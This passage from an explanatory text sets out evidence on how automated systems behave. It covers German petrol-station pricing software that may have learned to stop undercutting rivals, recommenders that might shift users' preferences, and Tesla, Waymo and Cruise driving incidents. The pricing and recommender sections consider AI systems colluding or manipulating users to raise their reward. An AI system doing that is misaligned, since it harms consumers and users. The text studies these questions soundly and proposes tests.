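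Records can also show when behaviour changed. If it changed just after a software update or a rival's decision, that event may serve as a natural experiment.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting

German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute, and websites and apps publish the prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study what happened when stations began using pricing software. Most of the details below come from their 2021 working paper of the same name, which covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018.

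No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from the prices. They measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival, then found the week with the sharpest break in each measure. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other, which gave 3,323 adopters. More than half seem to have adopted in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available in Germany.

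Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a later version of the study that used four measures, including how prices responded to crude oil shocks and local weather. That version classed about 20% of stations as adopters.

Adopters might have had higher margins for other reasons, such as better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, and used that prediction to estimate the software's effect. This works only if a brand's decision to support the software affects margins through the software alone. If a brand introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, the estimate would include the effects of both.

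In postcodes with two stations, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, when both had adopted algorithmic pricing, but did not detectably change when only one had. Later sources give somewhat lower figures. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations, and the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites 28% for markets with two.

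The 3.2-cent estimate is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5.5 cents. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations.

The increase took time to appear:

| Time since adoption | Change in margin if one station adopted (cents per litre) | Change if both adopted (cents per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 | 0.6 |
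| 7 to 12 months | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| More than a year | −0.1 | 3.9 |

Only the 3.9 cent figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. We would expect the delay if the algorithms had to learn to keep prices high, as they did in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. But people can also be slow to raise prices, so a delay doesn't show that software did the learning. Assad and colleagues mention that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise theirs.

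The stations also changed how they reacted to each other. After both had adopted, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut within five minutes by cutting its own price. Responses to price rises did not increase similarly. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more undercut the cheaper one on about 10% of days. After both had adopted, this practically stopped.

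### Other explanations for the higher margins

The software might have raised margins simply by predicting demand and wholesale costs better. If so, stations with no competitor in their postcode should also have gained. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in the average margins of such stations, but their estimate is imprecise. The estimated increase was 0.3 cents for stations without competitors and 0.9 cents for the others, and the two effects could be the same size. The contrast between one and two adopters in the same postcode is better evidence that competition changed.

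Margins were low at first and rose later. If the algorithms had set high prices because they had not yet learned to compete, margins would have started high and then fallen. Yet Douglas and colleagues showed that some kinds of learning can raise prices without any threat. Their model might explain part of the rise in margins, but it doesn't explain the faster reactions in Germany, because its sellers can't see each other's prices and so couldn't respond to a rival's cut within five minutes.

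Two stations may have used the same supplier, whose software could have coordinated their prices. Assad and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't know which software any station used. A trade magazine had reported that software from the Danish company a2i was available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there.

The algorithms may also have been programmed to match price cuts, rather than having learned to punish them. Suppliers advertised quick responses to competitors, and one advertised avoiding price wars. A fixed matching rule would make undercutting unprofitable from the first day, so it doesn't explain the year's delay by itself, but station managers might have needed that long to notice the change. The faster reactions also don't show the costly punishment that Dorner requires, since matching a rival's price may just be the best way to keep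 customers. The disappearance of undercutting looks more like restraint, Dorner's alternative sign.

The high margins could therefore be an intended means of earning profit, or an unintended one if the owners wanted software that would compete harder. They could also be partly a side effect of fast price matching. To narrow this down with a forced-deviation test, the owner of one station could cut its price by a cent on randomly chosen days and raise it by a cent on others. If the rival's price repeatedly changed within minutes, that would show its system reacts to the price itself, because changes in wholesale costs would not keep coinciding with random dates. To test whether the system reacts to protect later profit, its developer would have to retrain a copy with less weight on future profit and see whether the reaction weakened.

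Clark and Ershov propose that regulators take a census of petrol-pricing software and test suspicious algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. They also point out that there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands in the study.

### Newer evidence on pricing

Since 1 April 2026, German law has let petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon, although they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) estimates that the rule increased petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents per litre, with no significant effect on diesel margins. The paper compares the weeks before and after the change at about 15,000 stations and finds that the effect weakened over time.

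The new law is a kind of unplanned adaptation test, because it changed what happens after a price cut. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon now can't raise it again until the next day. Stations evidently adapted, but the published prices don't show whether an algorithm, a manager or a head office was responsible. The estimated effect is also larger than the one Assad and colleagues attributed to software, so a change in market rules can raise margins considerably even if no algorithm has learned anything new. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, describe mixed evidence from Austria, where this kind of rule began. Some studies found benefits, while others found higher margins or no effect on prices.

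People may also limit what the software does. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many did, but the experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm raised prices, because people repeatedly overrode or undercut it. This also affects how to interpret the German data, since a station can own the software and still leave some decisions to a manager.

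Official cases have mostly concerned shared information. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would restrict the use of competing landlords' private data in those recommendations. The case provides little evidence about whether algorithms learn to threaten each other.

### Recommendations and what users choose

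Someone who watches a lot of partisan videos on YouTube may be following the site's recommendations or their own taste. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to separate the two in their 2024 paper *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The accounts first copied a real person's viewing history. Some then kept copying that person, while others picked from the recommendations by a fixed rule.

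On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than those that copied people. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not, on average, pushing users towards partisan videos at the time. An audit that uses automated accounts can't directly detect user tampering, because those accounts have no preferences to change, but it could still look for traces of the polarising strategy that emerged in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. If a real recommender kept offering an account content it never chose, and did so more than was needed to learn the account's tastes, that would be worth investigating.

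Experiments with real users can measure changes in their attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and political behavior in an election campaign?*, published in 2023. Around the 2020 US election, they moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't change significantly. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta introduced emergency changes to its ranking during the study, so the comparison may not hold for the normal feed.

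A later experiment on X switched some users to the ranked feed and others away from it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues report that seven weeks on the ranked feed in 2023 increased engagement among users who had previously seen the newest posts first, and made their views on some political questions more conservative. Users who moved from the ranked feed to the newest posts showed no comparable change. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving it, which the researchers say partly explains the difference. If something similar happens on Facebook, turning the algorithm off for three months would not reveal all its earlier effects.

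Outsiders can sometimes change a feed without the platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Showing people more or fewer posts expressing hostile or antidemocratic attitudes towards the other party shifted their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose the order of the posts, so the result shows how people respond to a feed but doesn't show the goal of X's own algorithm.

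None of these experiments isolates a change in people's preferences that raises a recommender's later reward. The X experiment comes closest, because it found a lasting change in whom people followed and higher engagement on the ranked feed. But engagement could rise just because the algorithm shows people more of what they already click on.

A platform could separate these explanations in two stages. First, it would give one random group the ranked feed and another the newest posts for several months, then give both groups the same feed. If the first group still clicked more, the ranked feed had probably changed them in a way that increased their clicks. To test whether its recommender acts for the sake of those later clicks, the platform could then retrain one copy with credit for later clicks and another without it, and compare what they recommend to the same users.

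For now, the political shift on X is best classed as a side effect, since a system optimising only for the next click could have caused it. It would instead be an unintended means if the algorithm recommended different posts when changing users no longer increased its reward. The YouTube audit gives no reason to suspect either kind of influence towards partisan videos.

### Stop signs and school buses

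In 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose driver-assistance software could roll through junctions where every road had a stop sign. Tesla had designed this feature and released it in October 2020, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could roll through at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions were met. For example, the feature had to be on in the settings, every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be nearby. Without this record, a passenger might have guessed that the software had picked up the habit from human drivers or had learned that stopping wastes time.

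Rolling through was therefore an intended means of crossing the junction, even though the regulator considered it undesirable. Tesla's explanation confirms this, but an outsider with a test track could have found good evidence for it by changing one condition at a time. If the car always rolled through when the speed limit was 30 and always stopped when it was 35, a written rule would be the most likely explanation. A habit learned from human drivers would probably fade more gradually as the limit rose, although a learned policy can also have sharp thresholds.

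Manufacturers don't always report the cause of a behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, on Tesla's 2023 recall, covers manoeuvres such as continuing straight from a turn-only lane and marks the cause "not reported". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo cars that had hit chains and gates, also gives no cause. Driving straight on from a turn-only lane could be a programmed choice, a copied human habit or a learned way to save time. An engineer could retrain the software with no reward for saving time, then without human examples of the manoeuvre, and check each time whether the manoeuvre disappeared.

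A more detailed explanation came after a series of incidents with Waymo's robotaxis in 2025. Some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it had opened an investigation after a media report of one incident and would look for others. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles a week after that letter.

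Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One part was meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It caused no such problem until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions related to this behaviour.

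The cars drove on to clear the road when they should have stayed still, and breaking the school bus law was a side effect. The software was giving too much weight to keeping out of the bus's way, but someone who saw only the cars might have thought that they had learned to put their passengers' journey times above children's safety.

Waymo could test its explanation by replaying the scenes in a simulator with the old and new prediction software, each with and without the feature for priority vehicles. If the explanation is complete, the car should drive on only when it has both the new software and the feature. The company finished updating its cars in November 2025 so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the road over waiting for a bus.

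Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update, and that the agency is now examining whether the update fixed the defect. This suggests that the original explanation didn't cover every cause. It doesn't prove that the update failed, because a count of incidents can also rise when there are more cars on the road or more people watching for violations.

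At least one later incident involved a human mistake. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents separately from NHTSA, has not yet determined the probable cause.

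From the street, this incident would have looked the same as those in the recall, but it seems closer to an accident caused by false information. Replaying the scene with the answer "Yes" would show whether the answer changed what the car did. Three cars also passed the bus in the next lane while the Waymo was waiting, so the engineers should remove them in another replay, in case the other drivers influenced the software. Asking the assistant was an instrumental step, since it took time and gained only information, but it was one the designers clearly intended.

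### What crash investigations can establish

Engineers with access to the software can sometimes explain a crash that looks much more sinister from outside. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The robotaxi pulled over because it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after some collisions.

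Pulling over was again an intended means, and the dragging was a side effect of doing so in the wrong situation. An engineer could check this by replaying the collision in simulation and giving the software the correct collision type. If the car then stayed where it was, the misclassification would explain the movement. If it still pulled over, the engineer would have to examine how the software weighed leaving the lane against the danger of moving.

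NHTSA (2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, after the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. The regulator opened an investigation, but investigators have not published a comparable explanation for this crash. The reported facts fit an accident, though they don't show whether a more careful policy could have avoided the crash.

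With the car's software and a good simulator, investigators could apply the collision test proposed by Cano Córdoba and colleagues. If, once the child became visible, no policy could have changed the probability of a collision much, the car's last-second choices would reveal little about its aims. The investigators should then start the simulation earlier, as the car approached a school at drop-off time, and see whether it slowed down more when children and double-parked cars were nearby.
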